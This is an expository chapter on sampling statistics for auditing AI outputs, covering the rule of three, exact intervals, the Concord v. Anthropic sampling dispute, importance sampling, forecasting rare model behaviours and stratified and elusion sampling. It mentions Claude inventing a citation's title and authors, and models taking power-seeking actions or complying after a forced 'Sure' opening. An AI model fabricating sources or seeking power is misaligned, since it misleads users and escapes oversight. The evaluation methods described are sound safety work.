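The hospital's plan of 465 summaries works because the defects it looks for are fairly common. At a 2% defect rate, the sample would contain about nine defective summaries. Many of the defects that worry people most are far rarer. OpenAI's expert found copied articles at a rate of 1.2 per million conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 465 conversations would have a more than 99.9% chance of containing no copied articles.

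### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reviews *n* random outputs and finds no defects. If the true rate is *p*, each output has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, and the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor can rule out any rate at which a clean sample would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

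The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) made it familiar to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 400 clean outputs, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.75%, and the exact limit is about 0.746%.

An auditor can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To show that a defect rate is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs to review about 300,000 outputs and find no defects. At three minutes each, that takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. On a service that sends 2.5 billion replies a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 25,000 defective replies daily.

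If a sample of *n* outputs contains no defects, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the defect rate is about 3/*n*. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/*n*. A one-sided 99% limit is about 4.6/*n*.

As with the hospital's lots, requiring a sample with no defects fails many good systems. If the true rate were 1 in a million, ten times better than the company needs to show, a sample of 300,000 outputs would still contain at least one defect 26% of the time. A plan that allows one defect needs about 474,000 reviews, and the same system would pass it 92% of the time.

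The auditor has to choose between those plans before reading any outputs. If the auditor reads 300,000 outputs and goes on to 474,000 only if one defect appears, a system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

### Intervals for a handful of defects

The common approximation for the margin of error, which uses the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, fails badly at these counts. With no defects, the estimated rate is zero and so is the margin, so an auditor who found nothing wrong in ten outputs would report a defect rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. With one defect, the interval extends below zero.

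The normal approximation works poorly here partly because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while counts of rare events are skewed. It also calculates the margin of error from the sample's own defect rate, so a count that is low by chance makes the interval too narrow. A nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time when the sample is large enough to contain three defects on average, and 63% of the time when it contains one on average.

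Exact intervals avoid this by using the probabilities of the counts themselves. When defects are rare and the sample is large, the chance of finding *k* of them depends only on the expected number, λ, which is the sample size times the true rate:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This is the Poisson distribution. As with the 12 defects in 400, the lower end of the interval is the λ at which a count that high or higher has a 1 in 40 chance, and the upper end is the λ at which a count that low or lower has the same chance.

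| Defects found | Usual approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 60 | 44.8 to 75.2 | 45.8 to 77.2 |
| 300 | 266 to 334 | 267 to 336 |

Dividing these by the sample size gives rates. Three defects in a million outputs give a range of 0.6 to 8.8 per million, so the true rate could be nearly three times the estimate or about a fifth of it. With 60 defects, the two methods differ by only a couple of defects at each end, and the approximation is good enough for planning.

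### A formula for the relative margin

To plan an estimate, the auditor chooses a relative margin of error, *E*, and sets the approximate margin equal to *E* times the rate. Solving for the sample size gives:

$$Z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = E\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{Z^2(1-p)}{p\,E^2}$$

*Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Multiplying both sides of the formula by *p*, and ignoring the 1 − *p* because it is so close to 1, gives the expected number of defects the sample needs, about 3.84/*E*². A relative margin of 25% requires about 61 defects, 10% requires 384, and 5% requires more than 1,500. These numbers are about the same for any low defect rate, but the lower the rate, the more outputs the auditor must draw to find that many defects.

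The mortgage cases are therefore a poor guide to sample size when defects are rare. MassMutual's statistician needed 96 loans per pool for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which is 20% of the defect rate if half the loans are bad. Estimating a defect rate of 0.006% to within 20% of its value takes 1.6 million records.

### One million, 24.5 million or 5 million

In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, a court had to choose these numbers. The dispute covered six months of prompts to Claude and its replies, from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen accepted that searching all of them for typical uses was too burdensome. Her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 2025) instead required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" that included records from before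 and after the publishers sued on October 18, 2023, and kept each prompt with its output. It also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the six months.

The parties couldn't agree on a size. Anthropic offered a million records, relying on one of its data scientists, Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*. She used the relative-margin formula and assumed that 0.006% of records were requests for song lyrics. With a 25% margin:

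$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99994}{0.00006 \times 0.25^2} \approx 1{,}024{,}365$$

In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers accepted the 0.006% figure for the sake of argument but wanted a 5% margin of error, which they said would require a sample of 24.5 million records.

Without any correction, the formula gives 25.6 million. The 24.5 million figure most likely includes the correction for population size, which divides the sample size by about 1 + *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of records in the population. A population of roughly 570 million records would account for the difference. The actual number is under seal, but Chen described the dataset as "hundreds of millions of records", which is consistent with that estimate.

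The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 23, 2025) set the sample size at 5 million. Under questioning, the publishers' expert had accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen had accepted 10% to 50%, so the ranges overlapped between 10% and 25%. Judge Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which she said would balance the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. That percentage was probably calculated from the sample size, since 5 million is a round number and 11.3% is not.

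| | Relative margin | Records | Expected lyric requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| Court | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | about 1,500 |

If the dataset did hold 570 million records, 0.006% of them would be about 34,000 lyric requests. Anthropic's margin would put the total between roughly 26,000 and 43,000, the court's between 30,000 and 38,000, and the publishers' between 32,500 and 36,000. It's hard to think of a legal question that would depend on the difference between the last two ranges. Increasing the sample from 1 million records to 5 million more than halves the margin, but adding another 19.5 million reduces it by only about six percentage points.

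Van Keulen struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin because Claude had invented an article's title and authors when Anthropic's lawyers used it to format a citation. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic explained for Anthropic that Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, who wrote the real article, recommend relative margins between 10% and 50% for rare events. McGrath and Burke considered wider margins too imprecise and narrower ones likely to require impractically large samples. The publishers objected in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that this range doesn't make 25% a settled standard. They were right, but their own 5% margin is below the recommended range.

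### The guess that drives the answer

Both sides' calculations depended on a rate of 0.006%, which nobody had measured with a random sample. Chen based her view that lyric requests were rare on a manual review of some records during negotiations over search terms, and on what Anthropic had produced by then. If the true rate were 0.001%, a sample of 5 million would contain about 50 requests and the margin would be 28%. If it were 0.06%, the sample would contain about 3,000 and the margin would be under 4%.

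Chen wrote that the required size "consistently converges around 1 million records" across different scenarios, but the convergence comes from the scenarios she chose. Her three scenarios require 614,595, 960,304 and 1,024,365 records. She paired the lower prevalence of 0.006% only with the looser 25% margin. With the 20% margin she used elsewhere, that prevalence would require 1.6 million records. A prevalence of 0.001% with a 25% margin would require 6.1 million.

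A pilot sample would have been a better basis. Searching 200,000 random records would have found about 12 lyric requests at the assumed rate, and about 120 if the true rate was ten times higher. The parties could also have fixed the number of hits instead of the number of records, a method the biologist J. B. S. Haldane described in 1945. The auditor keeps drawing records until the sample contains, say, 300 hits, which gives a relative margin of about 11% whatever the prevalence. This suits records that software can search easily, although the company can't know in advance how many it will have to produce.

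The 0.006% was also a rate of requests, while the publishers complained about replies. If Claude supplied lyrics in a tenth of those cases, 5 million records would contain about 30 such replies, too few for a relative margin narrower than 36%.

The publishers' best argument for a bigger sample was that a single assumed prevalence was too crude for a case involving many kinds of prompts and outputs. A type of request one tenth as common as lyric requests would appear about 6 times in a million records, 30 times in 5 million and 147 times in 24.5 million. An auditor who needs separate rates for several types of defect has to choose a sample large enough for the rarest of them.

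The publishers gave a less persuasive example when they said a million records would be too few to catch events such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for lyrics. If the dataset held 570 million records, any one conversation would have only about a 4% chance of being in even the publishers' sample. Finding a particular person's prompts requires searching that person's account.

Anthropic accused the publishers of inconsistency for alleging massive infringement while asking for a sample suited to events as rare as lightning strikes. The two positions are mostly compatible, because an event can be very rare per record and still happen tens of thousands of times in six months.

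Deciding what to count was still a problem more than a year later. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that the federal judge hearing the case was frustrated that she wasn't getting clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Both sides had asked her to rule without a trial, and according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), she had not done so by late October 2026.

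### "Statistically significant"

The March order called for a statistically significant sample. Chen pointed out in a footnote that the term doesn't apply to samples and instead describes the result of a test, such as whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would easily produce. She took the judge to mean a "representative" sample, large enough to estimate the prevalence accurately.

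That reading still combines two separate requirements. Random selection makes a sample representative, apart from chance, and size determines its precision. Van Keulen also combined them when she described 11.3% as within the range that would yield a representative sample. Five million records from one weekend would meet the margin but represent only that weekend. An order avoids this confusion if it specifies the population, a random draw and a relative margin for a stated rate.

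The publishers cited a 2013 ruling in a case over Countrywide's mortgage securities for the principle that a sample must be large enough to support the conclusions drawn from it. Anthropic cited a 2018 ruling, in a mortgage case against Morgan Stanley, that properly conducted sampling is not guesswork. Neither principle favours a sample of 1 million over one of 24.5 million.

Anthropic also cited earlier rulings to show that the sampled percentage should fall as the population grows. One court had approved sampling 5% of 43,000 people, or 2,150, and another had approved 15% of 13,000, or 1,950. The two samples were nearly the same size, which is roughly what a statistician would recommend.

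### Half the sample from four weeks

Van Keulen ordered 2.5 million records from September 22 to October 18, 2023 (27 days), and another 2.5 million from October 19, 2023 to March 22, 2024 (156 days). Each draw was random, but a record from the first period was much more likely to be chosen than one from the second, unless Claude was several times busier during the first.

Equal halves are a good design for comparing Claude before and after the lawsuit. At the assumed prevalence, each half would contain about 150 lyric requests and have a relative margin of 16%. But nobody should add the two halves together and treat the result as the rate for the six months. Suppose 15% of all records came from the first period, and the rate was 0.02% then and 0.004% afterwards. The combined sample would contain 600 requests, a rate of 0.012%. The population's rate would be:

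$$0.15 \times 0.02\% + 0.85 \times 0.004\% = 0.0064\%$$

The pooled figure is nearly twice the correct rate. Anthropic knows how many records each period contains, so an analyst with those counts can calculate it. Even if the rate were the same in both periods, the relative margin would be about 14% rather than 11.3%, because half the sampled records come from a period that counts for only 15% of the result. The order barring Anthropic from disputing that the sample is representative doesn't change these calculations.

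The early period raises another difficulty because the publishers' investigators were prompting Claude for lyrics before the suit. When defects are rare, a few thousand test prompts can distort the rate. If 3,000 of them fell within those 27 days, and the period held 85 million records, the sample would include about 90 of them, compared with only about 150 lyric requests from ordinary users. Chen had warned of this when she objected to the publishers' earlier proposal to take records from fixed days around the filing of the complaint.

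In October 2025 the court ordered the publishers to count how many of the 5 million pairs were their own, how many of those produced lyrics and how many failed. The publishers and Anthropic disagreed over whether the order also covered another 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the songs' titles and lyrics (Concord Music Group and Anthropic, *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order*, 2025). The publishers argued, reasonably, that figures from those records could mislead because the records were not a random sample. By April 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs they complained about, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

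### When no affordable sample will contain a defect

Software can search 5 million records for known lyrics, but other defects need a person to read the output, and some are much rarer than 0.006%. For a defect that occurs once in 10 million outputs, estimating the rate to within even a 25% relative margin would take more than 600 million reviews. The auditor can use a classifier to pick out suspicious outputs for review, but a developer testing its own model has two further options.

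One is importance sampling, which means drawing from a different distribution in which defects are common and then correcting for the change. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of output *x* in normal use, *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered draw, and *D*(*x*) equal 1 if the output is defective and 0 if it isn't. Then:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,D(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,D(x)$$

The auditor samples from *Q* and weights each defect by *P*/*Q*. A developer can calculate this ratio because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of any reply.

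Suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain dangerous request. Once in 10,000 attempts it opens with "Sure", and half of the replies that begin that way are harmful, so the true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 20,000. The developer runs 400 tests and forces the opening "Sure" in a random half of them. About 100 replies are harmful, or 25% of the tests. Forcing the opening made it 5,000 times as common, so the developer divides 25% by 5,000 and gets 1 in 20,000. The margin of error is about 17% of that estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need about 2.7 million attempts to match that precision.

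Importance sampling is reliable only if the auditor has a good idea of where the defects are, because it can miss defects that the altered draw rarely reaches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the replies with other openings is also harmful. The true rate is then three times the estimate, but the 200 tests without "Sure" would miss these defects 98% of the time, and the margin of error would not reflect them. If the tests did find one, it would carry a correction factor of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold.

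Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the technique in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often very small models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular token. The true probabilities, which they established by running about 4 billion random inputs, ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal calculations, and both beat ordinary sampling with the same computing budget. But Wu and Hilton specified the distribution of inputs exactly. Nobody knows the probability of each request that real users will make, so a developer can correct for changes to the model's replies much more confidently than for changes to the prompts.

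### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to forecast defects that didn't occur in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to that query with the behaviour in question. An ordinary test records only whether the behaviour happened, so a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would both almost certainly pass. Measuring the probability shows that the first is more worrying.

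The developer can calculate the probability that a model will produce a specific harmful text by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token. To estimate the probability of a behaviour that could take many forms, the developer has to generate replies repeatedly, which takes more computation and can't detect probabilities as tiny as the first method can.

The method then uses only the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. It converts each one, *q*, into a score of −ln(−ln *q*), which rises as *q* does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the top of many distributions has a regular shape. If the scores have that shape, the highest one rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the test queries and extend it to the number of queries expected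 after release.

Suppose the riskiest query in a typical batch of 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in a million. The natural logarithm goes from −20.7 to −13.8, so it shrinks by a third. On a straight line of scores, it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
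| 100 | 1 in a billion | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would have at most a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour. According to the forecast, a million similar queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

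Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on larger batches of queries than those used to fit them. The method could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions when the number of queries grew by up to a thousand times. Most forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to fix a problem before release, but far too imprecise for a contract or a court. The relative margins in the *Concord* dispute ran from 5% to 25%, while a forecast of ten times the measured risk is off by 900%.

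The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test set contains, a problem Deming identified with every prediction from past data. It further assumes that the riskiest queries follow the same smooth trend as the others. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that makes the model comply half the time. A test set of 1,000 would contain no such query 98% of the time, and the fitted line would not reflect it. People who want harmful outputs look for such tricks and share the ones that work, so the method seems better suited to forecasting accidents than deliberate misuse.

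### How severity changes the tolerable rate

The right sample size depends on the defect rate to be ruled out, and that rate should depend on how much harm each defect does. If a serious error in a medical summary costs $10,000 on average, one such error per 100,000 summaries does as much harm as a ten-cent annoyance in every summary.

A single limit for all defects treats minor and dangerous errors alike. Under the hospital's plan, a week's summaries pass if a sample of 465 contains no more than five defects, whether those are misspelled ward names or wrong drug doses. Even if the sample contains no wrong doses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.65%, or 65 wrong doses in the week's 10,000 summaries. The hospital should therefore set a separate limit for dangerous errors before the review, although enforcing it may require an impractically large sample.

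Suppose the hospital will tolerate at most five wrong doses a year. At 10,000 summaries a week, that is about 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three the hospital would need some 312,000 clean reviews. The rule overstates the number needed here because the sample would be such a large share of the year's 520,000 summaries. If reviewers read 39% of the summaries, they would miss all of six wrong doses only 5% of the time (0.61⁶). But that still means more than 200,000 reviews and 10,000 hours of work to establish that patients had probably received no more than five wrong doses. The hospital would do better to have software compare every dose with the original record and send any mismatch to a pharmacist.

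## Dividing the population and sampling the risky parts more heavily

Software that checks every output divides the population into flagged and unflagged outputs. An auditor who reads only the flagged ones, much as Nomura reviewed its riskiest loans, can't tell how many defects the software missed. Missed defects can be a large share of the total, because the unflagged part is usually far bigger. To estimate the overall defect rate, the auditor has to sample both parts.

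In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the outputs into parts, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The auditor can sample one stratum much more heavily than another, but must assign every output to exactly one stratum before anyone reviews it and must know how many outputs each stratum contains.

### Two defects in the unflagged part

Suppose a service handles 2 million conversations in a month, and a classifier flags 20,000 of them as possibly harmful. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 300 defects. They read 4,000 of the other 1,980,000 and find 2.

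Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 20 in the population, and each unflagged one represents 495. These numbers are the weights. The 300 defects in the flagged sample therefore represent 6,000 in the population, and the 2 in the unflagged sample represent 990. The estimated total is 6,990, or 0.35% of all conversations.

Someone who ignored the weights would divide 302 defects by 5,000 reviews and report a rate of 6%, about 17 times too high. Reading so many flagged conversations does no harm as long as the analyst corrects for it. The classifier's mistakes don't bias the estimate either, because people judge every sampled conversation and the classifier only determines its stratum. (A classifier that serves as the judge needs separate treatment.)

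Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the unflagged part. The 95% interval for the flagged part runs from about 5,400 to 6,600 defects. For the unflagged part, where reviewers found 2 defects in a sample of 4,000, it runs from about 120 to 3,600. One more defect in that sample would have raised the estimate by 495, and so would a reviewer wrongly marking one output as defective.

Combining the two intervals by a standard method gives a range of about 6,000 to 9,600 defects for the month. A simple random sample of 5,000 would typically contain 17 defects, for an estimate of 6,800 and a range of about 4,000 to 10,900. The stratified interval is about half as wide, but most of the improvement is at the lower end. The simple random sample would include about 4,950 unflagged conversations, more than the stratified sample, so it is at least as good for limiting how many defects the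 classifier could have missed, but it would include only about 50 flagged ones.

### How many reviews each part should get

The general formulas for the estimated rate and its variance are:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

*W* is a stratum's share of the population, *p* is its defect rate (with a hat for the sample estimate), and *n* is the number of outputs reviewed in it. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. It is much harder to predict whether a flagged conversation is defective than an unflagged one, because 30% of flagged conversations are. But the variance depends on the square of each stratum's share, so the unflagged stratum, which is 99 times larger, accounts for about 85% of the variance in the example despite having four times as many reviews.

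Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the population. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to do better when the strata differ. For a fixed total of *n* reviews, the variance is smallest if:

$$n_h = n \times \frac{W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k W_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Neyman allocation assigns more reviews to a stratum that is large or whose outputs vary a lot. For rare defects, the best sampling rate rises roughly with the square root of the defect rate. Flagged conversations in the example are 600 times as likely to be defective as unflagged ones, but the auditor should sample them only about 20 times as heavily. Here is how 5,000 reviews would perform under different splits:

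| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Defects found, on average | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (proportional) | 4,950 | 17 | 40% |
| 858 (Neyman) | 4,142 | 259 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 302 | 21% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 751 | 25% |
| 4,500 | 500 | 1,350 | 56% |

A simple random sample has a relative margin of 47%, so the last split gives a less precise estimate than not stratifying, although it finds by far the most defects. The margins are approximate because the normal approximation is unreliable for a stratum with only a couple of defects.

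Neyman's formula requires the defect rates that the audit is supposed to find, but a rough guess is usually good enough. If the auditor's guess for the unflagged rate were ten times too high or too low, the relative margin would be 23% instead of 21%. But an auditor who trusts the classifier completely and guesses zero will assign no reviews to the unflagged part, and so will not find any defects the classifier missed.

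A team that needs examples of defects for retraining, rather than an estimate of their rate, may reasonably prefer the last row of the table. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small older model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels, simple random sampling found between 16 and 23 of the model's mistakes on average. A stratified method guided by the model's own uncertainty found between 70 and 79, but its estimate of the model's accuracy was often worse. Another method, which varied each answer's chance of selection, did well at both finding mistakes and estimating accuracy in one dataset. DistilBERT was wrong on 8% to 11% of the examples, and simple random sampling would find far fewer mistakes if they were as rare as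 the defects in the conversation example.

The apparent improvement from dividing the unflagged part further depends on trusting the classifier's lowest scores. Suppose 180,000 of the unflagged conversations had borderline scores, and these contained 900 of the 990 missed defects. With the best split of 5,000 reviews across three strata, the formula gives a relative margin of about 14%. But only about 1,840 of those reviews would cover the 1.8 million conversations with the lowest scores, and those reviews would probably find no defects. The upper limit of the exact interval for that stratum would then be 3,600 defects, the same as before.

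### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers face this problem in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents before a trial. A company with millions of files uses keywords or a classifier to choose which ones its lawyers will read, and discards the rest. The lawyers can check the choice by counting the relevant documents in a random sample of the discards. They call this elusion sampling because it measures what eluded the search.

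Reviewers have to check some of the discarded documents to estimate reliably how many relevant ones were missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviewing the selected documents, however many, cannot provide any useful guarantee about that number. Reviewers would see the same selected documents with the same labels whether all of the discarded documents were relevant or none were, so a guarantee based only on those labels can't rule out either case.

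They also proved that to reliably rule out *m* or more missed relevant items in a discard pile of *N*₀ items, an audit has to review on the order of *N*₀/*m* of them. Suppose someone hides *m* relevant items at random in the pile. An auditor who reads far fewer than *N*₀/*m* items will probably find none of them, and so can't distinguish this pile from one with no relevant items. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous results.

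In the conversation example, reviewing about 5,900 unflagged conversations and finding no defects would show with 95% confidence that the classifier had missed fewer than 1,000 defects. This is the zero-defect acceptance plan with the unflagged conversations as the lot. A better design could reduce the number of reviews by a factor of about three at most, because any audit with the same 5% risk of false assurance and a 95% chance of passing a classifier that missed nothing needs at least about 1,800 reviews on average.

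A low defect rate in the discard pile can also be misleading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the relevant items missed by the search make up no more than 0.5% of the collection. The search may still have missed half of the relevant items. The share of all defects that the classifier caught, which statisticians call sensitivity and lawyers call recall, is often more informative.

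Estimating sensitivity, the share of defects the classifier catches, requires a sample of the outputs it flagged and a sample of those it didn't. The classifier in the example caught an estimated 6,000 of 6,990 defects, or 86%. To guarantee a minimum sensitivity, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine the lowest plausible number caught with the highest plausible number missed, splitting the 5% risk of error between the two bounds. These are about 5,430 caught and 3,580 missed, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least 60%. A company that advertised 86% would be claiming much more than its 5,000 reviews support.

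These guarantees are exact for small samples, but only if the auditor fixes the classifier and the audit rule before seeing any labels. A developer who reads the missed defects and improves the classifier needs a fresh sample to certify the new version, because the developer used the old sample to design it. The main results also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers could be relied on to catch only 80% of the defects they read, the upper limit on missed defects would rise by a quarter.

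Elusion sampling might have narrowed the dispute over OpenAI's proposal to filter the 20 million logs by keyword. The publishers could have reviewed a random sample of the conversations that the search left out to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed. But to show that it had missed fewer than 1,000, they would have had to review nearly 60,000 of the excluded conversations and find none relevant. That would have taken about 3,000 hours at three minutes each, and software could search all 20 million far more cheaply.

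### A hundred loans from each pool

Investors in mortgage pools had another reason to divide the population, since they needed a separate answer for each pool. In 15 related suits, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) made claims about 449 securitisations backed by roughly 1.1 million loans. It planned to re-underwrite a sample and extrapolate the results. On December 3, 2012, Judge Denise Cote refused the banks' joint request to exclude that evidence. According to Orrick's summary of her order, the banks' objections affected at most the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility.

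The FHFA's expert, Charles Cowan, repeatedly proposed much the same design in mortgage cases. In *National Credit Union Administration Board v. RBS Securities, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas counted Cote's order among those that had found his method reliable. Cowan drew 100 loans from each pool, 25 from each of four strata based on the borrowers' FICO credit scores, and claimed a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Cote had thought it particularly important to examine the design early, because neither side should have to start re-underwriting without some assurance that the court would admit the samples. The parties to an AI audit can likewise avoid paying for a wasted review by agreeing on the strata and sample sizes before it starts.

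MassMutual's sample of 9,900 loans followed this pattern, with 100 from each of 99 pools. Saris described how Cowan would sort each pool by credit score into four equal groups and put each group in random order. He would take the first 25 loans in each group and keep the next 25 to replace any with missing files. He would then compare the samples with the whole pool on 11 characteristics.

Stratifying by credit score probably added little precision. If the defect rates in the four groups were 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, stratifying would reduce the margin from 9.8 points to 9.6, about as much as adding five loans to the sample. MassMutual's side was right that stratifying could not widen the margin, but only because each group's share of the sample matched its share of the pool. As the split of 4,500 and 500 reviews showed, a lopsided allocation can make the margin much wider.

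Taking 100 loans from every pool mattered far more. A simple random sample of 9,900 from all 278,609 loans would have estimated the overall defect rate to within about 1 point. But it would have included only about 18 loans from a pool of 500, giving a margin of error of about 23 points for that pool. If someone makes a separate claim about a group, that group needs its own adequate sample, even if it is small. In the suit over Flagstar's home equity loans, the insurer's expert drew 400 loans from each of two pools, though one was about twice as large as the other. *Law Debenture Trust Company of New York v. WMC Mortgage, LLC* (Haight, 2015) recounted that this gave a margin of error of 5 points for each pool, and that reviewers found material breaches in 606 of the 800 loans. The plan in the ResCap litigation to draw 150 loans for each lender followed the same rule, and a federal appeals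 court objected to a single sample taken from hundreds of trusts because it broke that rule.

Saris thought the defendants' strongest objection was that 57 of the 99 pools contained loans from several lenders, which may have followed different underwriting rules. MassMutual answered that it was suing over what the sellers had said about each pool as a whole, so the pool was the right group. That is a good answer when the seller's statement covered every loan. But in one securitisation, the documents gave underwriting criteria for only two of the three named lenders, and MassMutual dropped its claim. Cowan accepted that the margin of error could widen if a statement covered only, say, 20% of a pool. About 20 of the 100 sampled loans would then be relevant, and the margin would be about 22 points. Saris left the issue until she could see the results.

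The defendants also said that a margin of 10 points was too imprecise, since Cowan had used 5 points in other cases and two federal housing bodies used 2 points in their own quality checks. A margin of 2 points would have required sampling about 1,300 loans from an average pool of 2,800. Saris followed Cote's view that the margin affects the "persuasive power of the sample, not its admissibility". She noted that MassMutual bore the risk of a wide margin, because it might have to accept a lower estimate of the defect rate.

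She was more lenient about the final calculation. Cowan said he might try as many as 20 methods of extrapolation after seeing the results, and would choose the one with the smallest margin of error. The defendants' statistician, Arnold Barnett, objected that the design had already determined the formula. Barnett had the better argument, because even if each of the 20 methods produced a valid 95% interval, always reporting the narrowest could make the true coverage lower than 95%. An auditor should choose both the strata and the formula before the review.

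### Fifty-three missing files

The replacement loans caused more trouble than the stratification. Before the Nomura trial, the FHFA's reviewer did not re-underwrite 61 of the 700 loans in the original samples because their files were inadequate. Nomura's *Defendants' Pretrial Memorandum of Law* (2015) pointed out that 53 of them came from a single group of 100. Cowan supplied 96 replacements for that group, and the reviewer could not re-underwrite 12 of those either. Nomura and its co-defendant RBS argued that the final sample was no longer random because it depended on which loans the reviewer had declined to assess. They also argued that Cowan had not tested whether the sample was still representative.

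Their objection was sound for that group but weak for the other six, where only 8 of 600 loans were unusable, too few to change the results much. In the affected group, suppose 24 of the 47 usable loans were defective. Depending on the other 53, anywhere from 24% to 77% of the original sample could have been defective. Using replacements could narrow the interval, but it couldn't show whether loans with poor files were worse than the others. If they were, replacing them with better-documented loans would have favoured the banks.

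The overall figure of 8.7% missing would have hidden this problem. An auditor of AI outputs should likewise report the number of missing records in each stratum. Even 20 missing conversations out of 5,000 selected could matter more than the 2 defects found in the unflagged part if all 20 were among the 4,000 selected from it. Treating all 20 as defective would raise the estimate for that part from 990 defects to 10,890.

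Reporting many groups separately takes a lot of reviewing. A company that supplies 200 hospitals and wants a margin of about 5 points or better for each would need up to 400 reviews per hospital, or 80,000 in all. At three minutes each, that is 4,000 hours. The company could then estimate its overall rate very precisely, provided it weighted each hospital by the number of summaries it received. But even if every sample were perfect, up to about ten of the 200 intervals would, on average, miss the true rate, so the hospital with the worst result may not actually be the worst.

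### Outputs that fail together

The auditor divides the population into strata and samples from every one. Clusters are groups of related outputs, such as those from the same conversation, user or company, and the auditor samples only some of the clusters. Reviewers often prefer to read several outputs from each chosen cluster, because they have to understand a conversation before they can judge any reply in it.

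The drawback is that outputs in a cluster tend to fail together, partly because a model repeats its early mistakes. A user who wants harmful material may also ask for it every day. If a business sends thousands of requests using a template with an ambiguous instruction, nearly all the replies may be wrong in the same way, and reading 100 of them provides little more information than reading one.

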